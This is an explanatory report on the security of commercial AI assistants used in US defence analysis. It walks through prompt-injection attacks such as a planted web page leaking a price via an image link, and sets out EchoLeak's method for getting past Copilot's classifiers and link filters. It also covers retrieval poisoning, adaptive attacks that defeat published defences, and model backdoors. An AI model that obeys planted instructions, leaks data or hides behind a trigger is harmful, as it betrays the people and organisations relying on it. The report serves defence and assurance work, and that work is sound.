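# Cybersecurity assurance for AI systems used in government and defence analysis

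## What are these systems, and what does security assurance mean?

Security assurance is evidence-based confidence that a system meets its security requirements. Governments have long demanded it for the computers that hold their sensitive files, and now have to work out what it means for the commercial AI models that officials use to search, summarise and analyse those files. Most of these are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and produce new text in reply to a request. A private company builds the model, usually for the general market, and a government buys access to it. The government often cannot inspect how the model works, and it cannot list in advance everything the model might produce.

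The United States has published more about its use of such systems than any other government, but it recently changed its official term for them. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in most official documents. According to the National Law Review, the new term covers exactly the technologies that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, and agencies need not revise older regulations or contracts. The order also called for a proposed statutory definition within 60 days, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so the legal meaning could still change. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website has moved from AI.mil to SI.mil, as Vincent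 (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same departmental web pages, so anyone searching for current rules has to try both. The administration also calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, although a formal change of name needs an act of Congress. This report uses "AI" and "Department of Defense" except in titles and quotations.

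### The parts of an assistant

In a hypothetical case, a defence policy team must compare three possible overseas bases, Sites A, B and C, and recommend one. The team uses a vendor's model that can search 40,000 internal documents and the open web. The internal documents include cost estimates, engineering surveys, legal advice, earlier agreements with the three host governments, and notes on how much the department is willing to pay.

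In June 2026, the CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into the department's general AI platform, starting with Google's Gemini model (CDAO, 2026).

Suppose an analyst asks which site could receive aircraft soonest. The software starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor or operator has written for the model. It then searches the document store for passages relevant to the question and copies the best matches into the model's input, a step called retrieval. It may do the same with web pages. The model therefore receives one long text containing the instructions, question, internal passages and web extracts, and generates its answer from all of it. If the model can also act through tools, for instance by sending email or running code, it is called an agent.

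| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates the answer | The vendor that trained it |
| Hosting cloud | Runs the model and carries the data | A cloud company, under government rules |
| Document store | Holds the 40,000 files | The department, which sets who may read what |
| Tools | Search the web, send mail, run code | Whoever configures the assistant, sometimes ordinary staff |
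| Users | Ask questions and act on the answers | The department, through accounts and training |

Who controls a model depends largely on the terms on which the developer supplies it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement for classified work in which the company keeps much of the control. The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI operates the "safety stack" around them, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for forbidden uses, and it can update those classifiers itself. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff. The developer of an open model, by contrast, releases the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds them can run or alter it. Nvidia's Nemotron models are open in this way, and TechSpot notes that the department can inspect and modify them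 for its own purposes. The department then also takes on more of the work of keeping them safe.

More people control the tools than any other part of these systems. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had built 100,000 agents on the department's platform by April 2026. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a team that built an agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with the soldiers who would use it. Working alongside those soldiers is probably why the agent was useful, but it also means that a central security office is no longer the only one deciding what a model may access.

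The systems also differ in the documents they store. The Army's chatbot for recruiters draws on a curated set of approved guidance. The department's general platform also accepts files that users upload and keeps their past conversations, as CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) describes. Both the uploads and the conversations add to the material that must be protected.

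### How far use has spread

That platform is GenAI.mil, which the Department of Defense opened in December 2025 for unclassified work, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's cloud tier for its most sensitive unclassified data. The department describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning and policy. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarising and analysing policy documents first among the expected uses. It also states that the data stay inside the government environment and are not used to train the company's public or commercial models.

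The department had 80,000 users of commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million people on GenAI.mil by June 2026, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million users out of a workforce of more than 3 million, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*.

These figures count everyone who has ever used the platform, so they are little guide to how heavily anyone relies on it. In May 2026 CDO Magazine reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users. That is about 44 prompts each since launch, or roughly two a week for someone who joined on the first day. Presumably some officials use it all day and many others tried it only once or twice.

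On 1 May 2026, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which correspond broadly to secret and top-secret work. Anthropic, whose Claude models had reached classified systems earlier, was absent after a contract dispute. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns the maker of Grok, supply models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the cloud on which models run and also build some of their own. Nvidia and Reflection develop open models, though Reflection had yet to release one when it signed.

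### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers and US law on federal information systems both divide security into three aims. Confidentiality means only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means the people who need it can get it reliably and in time.

For the basing team, a loss of confidentiality could be as simple as one of the host governments obtaining the note on the department's top price. The department would then have lost the negotiation over that site before it began. AI adds a less obvious risk, because an answer can need stronger protection than any of its sources. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom, quoted by MeriTalk, described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment plans, each properly protected.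 If someone asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, the answer would be an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. Lee's company sells security products, and he was describing a possibility, not an incident, but the reasoning is sound. It also applies to the basing files. A reader might learn very little from a single survey or budget line, but the model's summary of all the files could reveal which site the department is about to drop.

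Integrity is the security aim that matters most to analysis, and it is the hardest to monitor. Suppose someone changes a single figure in an engineering survey, so that the runway at Site B appears to need two years of repairs instead of six months. The model retrieves the survey, reproduces the altered figure accurately, and ranks Site B last. The change triggers no alert, and the memo still reads well. The system prompt and model weights also need protecting, because a change to either could bias every answer without altering any of the 40,000 documents.

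A language model can produce a false statement with no attacker involved, and the analyst who reads it cannot tell from the text alone whether the cause was an error, a forged document or tampering with the model. When the department launched GenAI.mil, it promised that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable" (CDAO, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Web search helps a model stay current, but it also brings in text that the department did not write and has not checked.

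Availability is lost if, for example, the assistant fails on the afternoon before the minister's meeting. The team then goes back to reading documents by hand, and with 40,000 of them it will not finish. How much harm an outage does depends on whether the old way of working still exists. The CDAO closed the stand-alone GAMECHANGER application on the day its replacement opened in beta, and expected the full service only later that summer. A partial outage is worse in one respect, because the analyst may not notice it. If the index drops the Site C folder without warning, the analyst still gets a fluent answer, but it is based on evidence from only two sites.

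The aims conflict. Cutting the assistant off from the web would protect the shortlist and keep out planted pages, but it would also block current news about all three host countries.

### Being secure and having evidence of it

Security assurance concerns the evidence that a system is secure. An official deciding whether to put the basing files into the assistant needs that evidence, because the vendor's reputation is not a sufficient basis for the decision. Assurance differs from security itself, since a system can be secure without having been checked, and one with many certificates can still have a vulnerability that no test covered.

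Public statements about these systems often conflate the two. In the launch announcement for GenAI.mil, officials wrote that the tools' certification for Impact Level 5 made them "secure for operational use". But a certificate is evidence only about what the assessors examined, at the time they examined it. The May 2026 agreements gave outsiders even less evidence of security, because a signed agreement shows only that two parties intend to work together. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight companies already had full authorisation to operate on classified networks, and that Pentagon spokespersons did not respond to a request for more information.

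Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary in July that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing and safeguards, and that the only evidence of success in its announcement was the number of employees using AI. Her requests included the full contract terms and an account of how the department compares the accuracy of different vendors' models on the same task. Warren is a critic of the whole programme, and her complaint shows only that the evidence is not public. The department may well hold test results that it has good reason to keep secret, since a list of known weaknesses would help attackers. In that case, anyone who has not seen the results has to rely on the word of those who have.

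Heavy use is poor evidence even of usefulness. Fortune (2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using the tools and that the quality of the resulting work remained unproven. Officials have said more than once that GenAI.mil cuts "many tasks from months to days", without explaining how anyone measured this. Captain Ryan Hetrick, whose team built the agent at Fort Campbell, gave a more specific figure, saying it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. That figure measures speed, but not whether the faster work was as accurate or as safe.

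Useful evidence starts from a claim specific enough to be proved false. A tester can try to disprove the claim that "an analyst without permission to read the Site C file cannot obtain its contents through the assistant", but "the assistant is secure" is too vague to test. Evidence also becomes outdated. A vendor that can update its model or classifiers can fix a weakness within hours, which is a strong argument for allowing updates, but the system in use in June will then differ slightly from the one tested in March. Someone has to notice the difference and be accountable for it. Vincent reported in November that the renamed Super Intelligence Office listed only two officials on its website, and that the Pentagon would not confirm who directs Maven, its main AI software for command and intelligence.

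### Who would attack

Foreign intelligence services are the most patient attackers, and several would be interested in the basing study. A rival power would want the shortlist and the defects engineers found at each site. The host governments, allies or not, would want to know the highest price on offer. A service might instead try to bias the recommendation, which is harder to detect than theft because nothing is taken.

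Criminals mostly want money. They steal passwords and files to sell, or lock a system and demand payment to unlock it. Advance knowledge of a basing decision, for example, would be valuable to anyone who could buy land near the chosen site.

Insiders already have accounts. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents with an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. An assistant that searches thousands of files on request would make collecting such documents quicker. Other insiders cause harm by accident. At the conference MeriTalk covered, Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent said that human resources staff at a hospitality company had uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added an AI assistant.

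A compromised supplier is a company the government trusts whose systems an attacker has broken into. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds's network software, and US agencies installed the updates. The basing team likewise depends on suppliers it has probably never met: the model's vendor, the cloud host, and whoever wrote the software that connects the model to the document store.

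These groups overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an insider or break into a supplier. Attacking an assistant that reads the open web takes less effort than any of these routes, because a person with no account and no contact inside the department can publish a page about Site B and wait for the model to fetch it.

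## How can hostile text take over an assistant?

A web page about Site B can misinform the model that fetches it. More seriously, the page's author can include an instruction, which the model may carry out using whatever access the analyst has. This attack is called prompt injection, a name the software developer Simon Willison gave it in 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant. The indirect form, in which the hostile text is in a web page, email or file that the assistant reads on someone else's behalf, matters more to a government because the attacker needs no account.

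Hostile text can take over an assistant because of how a language model processes the single long text it receives. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing in this process separates instructions from data. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers cured it by fixing the command first, so that the database can treat whatever the visitor types only as data. That cure depends on the strict grammar of a database language. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that ordinary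 prose has no such grammar. They cite measurements showing that neither careful prompting nor extra training reliably makes a model separate instructions from data.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

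### One attack on the basing study

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to know the most the department would pay for Site B. It publishes a web page about the airfield there, with accurate details of recent construction so that the page appears in search results. In one paragraph, the service instructs whoever is compiling a report on the airfield to look up the buyer's budget and attach it to a certain web address. The service can hide this paragraph from human visitors by using white text on a white background, though Microsoft (2025) notes that the attack needs no special formatting and can work from a plain text file.

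The attacker's page has no effect until an analyst asks the assistant about the runway at Site B and the retrieval system brings the page in. The attacker does not have to guess the analyst's exact words, because a page about the runway will match most questions about it, and a little-known airfield has few competing pages.

The input now contains the system prompt, the question, the internal note on price and the hostile page. Quite often the model generates a normal answer and the attack fails. When the attack succeeds, the answer still looks normal, but the model has added a link to an image whose address contains the price.

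Browsers load images automatically, so the analyst's browser sends this image's full address, including the price, to the attacker's server, which records it. The analyst sees a competent paragraph about the runway and perhaps a broken picture. If the assistant blocks images, the attacker can try a clickable link or a tool call instead. For example, an agent that can send email can email the price to the attacker. Microsoft also describes a one-bit leak, in which the attacker learns something just from whether the assistant used a tool. One bit is enough to answer a question such as "is their ceiling above our last offer?"

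Willison (2025) calls the three conditions for stealing data through an assistant the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. The basing team's assistant meets all three as soon as someone turns on web search, because a request for a web page can carry data in its address. A classified network with no route to the internet prevents the assistant from sending data out this way, but a planted passage can still change its answer.

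### EchoLeak

In the best-documented theft of this kind, researchers attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. An outsider could exploit it by sending one email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click on anything.

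The email first had to reach the model's input. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explained that the researchers wrote one very long message and divided it under routine office headings, such as staff leave and the induction of new employees, so Copilot's search could match some part of it to many everyday questions. Once Copilot retrieved the message, the instructions in it directed the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it in a web address. The information still had to get past several obstacles to reach the attacker.

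| Obstacle | How the researchers got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions | They worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | They had the model write the link in a variant format that the filter did not recognise |
| The user has to click the link | They had the model write an image instead, which the browser fetches by itself |
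| A browser rule that allows images only from approved sites | They sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetched the outside address for them |
| Copilot names the sources of its answers | The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out |

The attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, file storage, internal sites and Teams chats. The outsider could therefore read much of what the employee could, without logging in. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

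According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Partial repairs followed in April, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against a real customer. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the variant links from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from the model in some settings. When those options block outside mail, the assistant cannot summarise a letter from a host government.

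It is unclear whether a careful customer could have avoided the risk. Ravia wrote that, as far as the researchers knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, attributes the risk to Copilot's default configuration and mentions a setting that excludes external email. That setting may have been added with the fix. Microsoft may also have been using one approved list for its commercial and government versions, because the list Ravia published includes a storage address under ic.gov, the domain of the US intelligence agencies. Ravia reports no test on a government network.

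Copilot had a similar flaw before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 that let an email make the assistant gather private messages and hide them in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, the data-security company Varonis disclosed another flaw. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the attacker's instructions. When the victim clicked it, Copilot searched their mail and files, and the browser requested an image before Copilot's safety step had finished cleaning the answer. Bing, which was on the approved list, passed the request on. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

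OpenAI also blocked one way of stealing data through its assistant fairly promptly, and a researcher later found another. After the security firm Radware showed that an email could make ChatGPT add private data to a web address, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from altering addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports how a Radware researcher got round the ban. The researcher supplied a set of finished addresses, each standing for one character, and had ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the private data. OpenAI fixed this in mid-December 2025, about three months after it was reported.

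All of these were researchers' demonstrations, but criminals have started using injection too. The security firm Forcepoint found ten injection texts on live web pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One advertised a consultant, another contained full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer, and a third was written to make coding assistants delete files. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another firm, Zscaler, had found sites steering agents towards cryptocurrency payments. Neither report shows that anyone lost money. An intelligence service would presumably hide its text from security firms more carefully.

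### Poisoned document stores

A planted file can also corrupt an answer without containing any instruction. This kind of data poisoning works through the documents the model retrieves rather than through its training. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how little text it takes. They picked a set of questions and chose a false answer for each. Their attacker could add a few texts to the document store but could not read the other documents or send questions to the model.

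The retrieval software turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, scores how similar each document is to the question, and passes the *k* best-scoring documents to the model. Each planted text therefore has to score among the top *k* and then lead the model to the false answer. These aims can conflict, since a copy of the question would score very well but wouldn't lead the model to the false answer. To meet both aims, the researchers built each text from two parts, *P* = *S* ⊕ *I*, where ⊕ means joining them end to end. They wrote *I* first, to produce the false answer, and then added *S* to bring the whole text close to the question in meaning.

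On one standard set of questions, adding five such texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Five other attack methods each succeeded less than 70% of the time. Neither rewording the questions nor screening for statistically odd text stopped the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack, CorruptRAG, that needs only one planted text per question.

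The results transfer only partly to the basing study. Zou and colleagues tested questions with short factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive, on models as old as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. If software passes five documents to a model, five planted ones can fill every place. "When will the runway at Site B reopen?" also has a short factual answer, and one insider with permission to upload files could probably falsify it. "Which site should we choose?" draws on many more passages, so an attacker would find the answer harder to control directly. But the recommendation depends on the runway date, so the attacker needs to change only that date.

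*RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting the attack from the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. A department could try this on an open model it runs itself, but only the vendor can do so when the vendor runs the model.

In July 2026 researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft published an attack that combines false facts with injection. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) explains that the attack forges labels an agent relies on, such as an email's sender or a button's identity. Software separates these labels with punctuation. An ordinary program reads the punctuation by strict rules, but a language model interprets it loosely, so an attacker can type similar characters into a comment to create an entry that looks separate and trusted. The researchers made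 browser agents press "Buy Now" when the task called for "Read More". They also made a stranger's comment on a coding site appear to come from the project's maintainer. For the basing team, the equivalent would be a contractor's note that appears to come from the department's own engineers. Most existing defences look for text that reads like an order, which this attack does not use.

### Filters, training and the attacker who adapts

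Developers usually evaluate a new defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can reword an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks that adapt after each failure. The reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the automated attacks, a program writes a hostile text, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand.

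The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The twelve also included defences against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. These are results for some of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the request | Above 95% |
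| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

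Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the standard fixed attacks. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The test favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, could see the detector's confidence score. But anyone defending classified files has to assume a patient attacker who knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed.

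Filters are the easiest defence to add and to explain to an auditor, but the successful texts in this study often resembled office procedure. One presented deleting a file as a step required by company policy. The basing files are full of real instructions, from forwarding addresses to deadlines for comments, and a filter strict enough to catch the fakes would also block many of those. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* identifies another problem. A small, cheap classifier can miss an instruction wrapped in a puzzle that the larger model can solve, while a classifier as capable as the model makes every request slower and more expensive. Filters are still useful against lazy attackers, and several of the texts that Forcepoint found on live pages relied on stock phrases.

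Checking a model's output may work better than checking its input. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, code can recognise a password or a key far more easily than a fact. An answer could reveal the basing team's price ceiling by describing it as "roughly a third more than last year's lease". The bluntest output control is to forbid links, as Amazon did in its Q for Business assistant, but analysts then lose the quickest way to open a source and check it.

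Training has improved a lot since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people devised in a large public contest now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved. The Google DeepMind team wrote 100 scenarios in which a model does one job, such as booking a tutor, while planted text is meant to make it do something unrelated, such as logging someone's blood pressure. The attacks came from a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario in total.

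The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the swarm in 87 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, and in 66 when they had all 320. Three Chinese open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each held out in only one scenario. The results depended heavily on the attackers' ability. When the attacking agents ran on the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario. A perfect score can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model appears, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

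These figures should be read with caution because the researchers turned off Google's safeguards outside the model and chose harmless goals, which a model may be readier to carry out than a request to mail away a secret. In a smaller comparison with the outside safeguards on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. The team did not test Nvidia's Nemotron or any model from Reflection, although Nvidia and Reflection are the open-model suppliers in the department's classified agreements. Two earlier training methods also left models worse at their legitimate tasks while under attack, according to work that Narisetty and colleagues cite. Otherwise, training is the least troublesome defence for the customer, because the vendor does the work.

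### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

If the model cannot keep instructions separate from data, software outside the model can try to enforce the separation. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and in what order. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tags every piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks those tags before each tool call.

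In the basing case, the hostile page would arrive after the first model had fixed the plan, so it could supply a false date for the runway but could not add a step that sends an email. The price note also could not end up in a web address, provided someone had written a rule confining it to the team.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with planted attacks, an assistant using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% without it, and none of the injections its designers set out to stop succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these figures, also report that using CaMeL multiplies the text going into the model by about 2.8 and the text coming out by about 2.7. Developers have to rebuild an existing assistant to use CaMeL, but they do not have to retrain the model, which suits a government that buys access to one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans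 use a restricted form of the programming language Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will flow. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two indirect leaks, one of which works by triggering an error.

Some tasks do not fit the design because the assistant has to act on what it reads. For example, an analyst might ask it to read a host government's letter and book the inspections it requests. The usual safeguard is to have the analyst approve each booking, but people who have approved many routine steps tend to approve the next one out of habit.

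CaMeL has a more serious gap for policy analysis because it controls actions, and its designers explicitly exclude attacks that produce only text. A planted page that leads the model to rank Site B last breaks no rule about tools or recipients, but it still corrupts the memo. Forcepoint's researcher rates an assistant that can only summarise as low-risk. That is reasonable for someone comparing holiday prices, but a minister may act on the summary.

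### Fewer permissions for the agent

Least privilege, an old rule in computer security, gives a program only the access its current job requires. EchoLeak put so much at risk because Copilot could read nearly everything the employee could. An assistant restricted to the engineering surveys could not have leaked the price note, no matter what instructions an attacker had given it.

David C recommends a simple version that came out of an online exchange between Willison and another developer. While a model processes text from an outside party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. After reading a public web page, the basing assistant would have only a stranger's access, so it could not open internal notes or send mail. The Record reported that one person who made such a proposal accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The team could recover some of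 the lost capability by dividing the work. One assistant would read the web with no access to internal files, and an analyst would check its notes before passing them to a second assistant that has the files but no web connection. This is slower, and a hurried analyst might still pass on the hostile paragraph.

Progent, a system from 2025, automates the principle by checking every tool call against a list of permitted ones, and it can be added to an agent without rebuilding it. Its designers reported that attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attack, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack, which disguised the harmful step as already authorised, did no better, at 2.6%. With Progent, the share of legitimate tasks that the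 agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many calls to the model.

This is weak evidence that such controls would survive a determined attacker. The test used one handwritten attack on a weak model, and the researchers say that the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence. They also work for a company that builds security tools on this approach. The result is believable because of how the controls work. Clever wording can get past a classifier, but a rule that forbids mail to outside addresses applies whatever the model has read. The rule still has to be right, and in Progent a language model drafts the rules.

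The remaining safeguard is to require the user's approval. In Outlook, Copilot can draft a message, but a person has to send it. Microsoft describes this kind of consent as very effective but admits that it makes the product less convenient. It works only if users can see what they are approving. In the July 2026 attacks on browser agents, the approval box showed that the agent was about to click something, but not what or why.

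### Whether a fix is possible

David C is pessimistic about the model, but the rest of the argument is practical. Security teams should treat injection as a risk that no product will remove, and an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should not use a language model for that job. David C also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. Websites adopted databases before their developers understood the attack, and years of breaches followed even though a complete fix existed.

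System designers reply that a successful injection need not do harm. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to contain it, much as operating systems limit what an attacker can do with a programming error. Narisetty and colleagues are also more hopeful about the history. In their reading, engineers stopped the earlier attacks by changing the structure around the vulnerable component, after attempts to recognise hostile input had failed.

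The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. David C also recommends fixed limits outside the model, and Narisetty and colleagues also think the model cannot draw the boundary itself. The hopeful cases are those in which the harm has to pass through an action that ordinary software can check. Stealing the price note requires such an action, because the note has to leave by some route, and a department can close most of the routes if it accepts a less capable assistant. Closing routes does not solve the problem of a slanted recommendation, which reaches the minister by the same route as an honest one.

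As a last line of defence, David C recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, including failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. That should catch someone who experiments on the department's own system, but a better-equipped attacker could test attacks on a commercial version of the same model and send the department only the text that worked.

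## Can a model be corrupted before the government receives it?

An attacker who can alter the model itself can influence its answers without planting a page and hoping that the assistant retrieves it. The most concerning alteration is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the basing study, the trigger could be the name of the airfield at Site B. The assistant would answer well on every other subject and pass the department's tests, but it would understate the cost of repairs at that airfield. Analysts would activate the backdoor themselves whenever they named the airfield in a question.

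In 2019 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors, which it called trojans, in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that hidden triggers have not yet turned up outside research, but lists many places where an attacker could insert one.

### Where someone could alter a model

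In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples and human ratings to turn the model into a useful assistant. The vendor then stores, copies and delivers the finished weights as files. The table follows this order and includes evidence that Reese and colleagues collected.

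| Stage | What an attacker could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Publish poisoned pages, or take over pages that developers already use | Researchers have shown that it is practical |
| Fine-tuning data | Write bad examples or mislabel good ones | In experiments, between 0.5% and 5% of bad data was enough |
| Third-party components | Offer a corrupted starting model or settings file | Demonstrations with a misleadingly named model and with coding assistants |
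| Weight files | Edit the weights directly, or hide a program in the file | Researchers have found files containing malicious code on a model-sharing site |
| Vendor's staff and network | Change the training code, or break into the service that stores the model | An intern at ByteDance reportedly sabotaged model training |

An attacker can sometimes take over a trusted page simply by buying its web address, because large datasets are often spread across many domains and some owners let their registrations lapse. Will Pearce, a security researcher, explained at the 2023 Black Hat conference that the buyer of a lapsed domain could serve altered material to every developer who later downloaded from it. Developers could detect the change by checking the download against a fingerprint of the original page, but many did not.

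Developers often build on someone else's model, which makes components harder to trace. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A contractor's specialised tool may therefore derive from a Chinese model under a different name, and the buyer may not learn this unless the contract requires the supplier to disclose it. Early experiments on image classifiers showed that a backdoor can survive when another developer adapts the model for a new task.

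An attacker could also corrupt a model through the vendor's own systems. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in services run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to customers' private models. They reported the flaws and did not corrupt anything, but an intruder with permission to change those files could have corrupted them. Copying a model onto a classified network makes later tampering from outside much harder, but it also brings in any backdoor the model already has.

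### How training creates a backdoor

To create a backdoor by data poisoning, the attacker writes examples in which the trigger comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. These go into the training data among a far larger number of normal examples. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the examples better. Because the behaviour follows only the trigger, the model learns to connect the two, while the normal examples keep its other answers normal.

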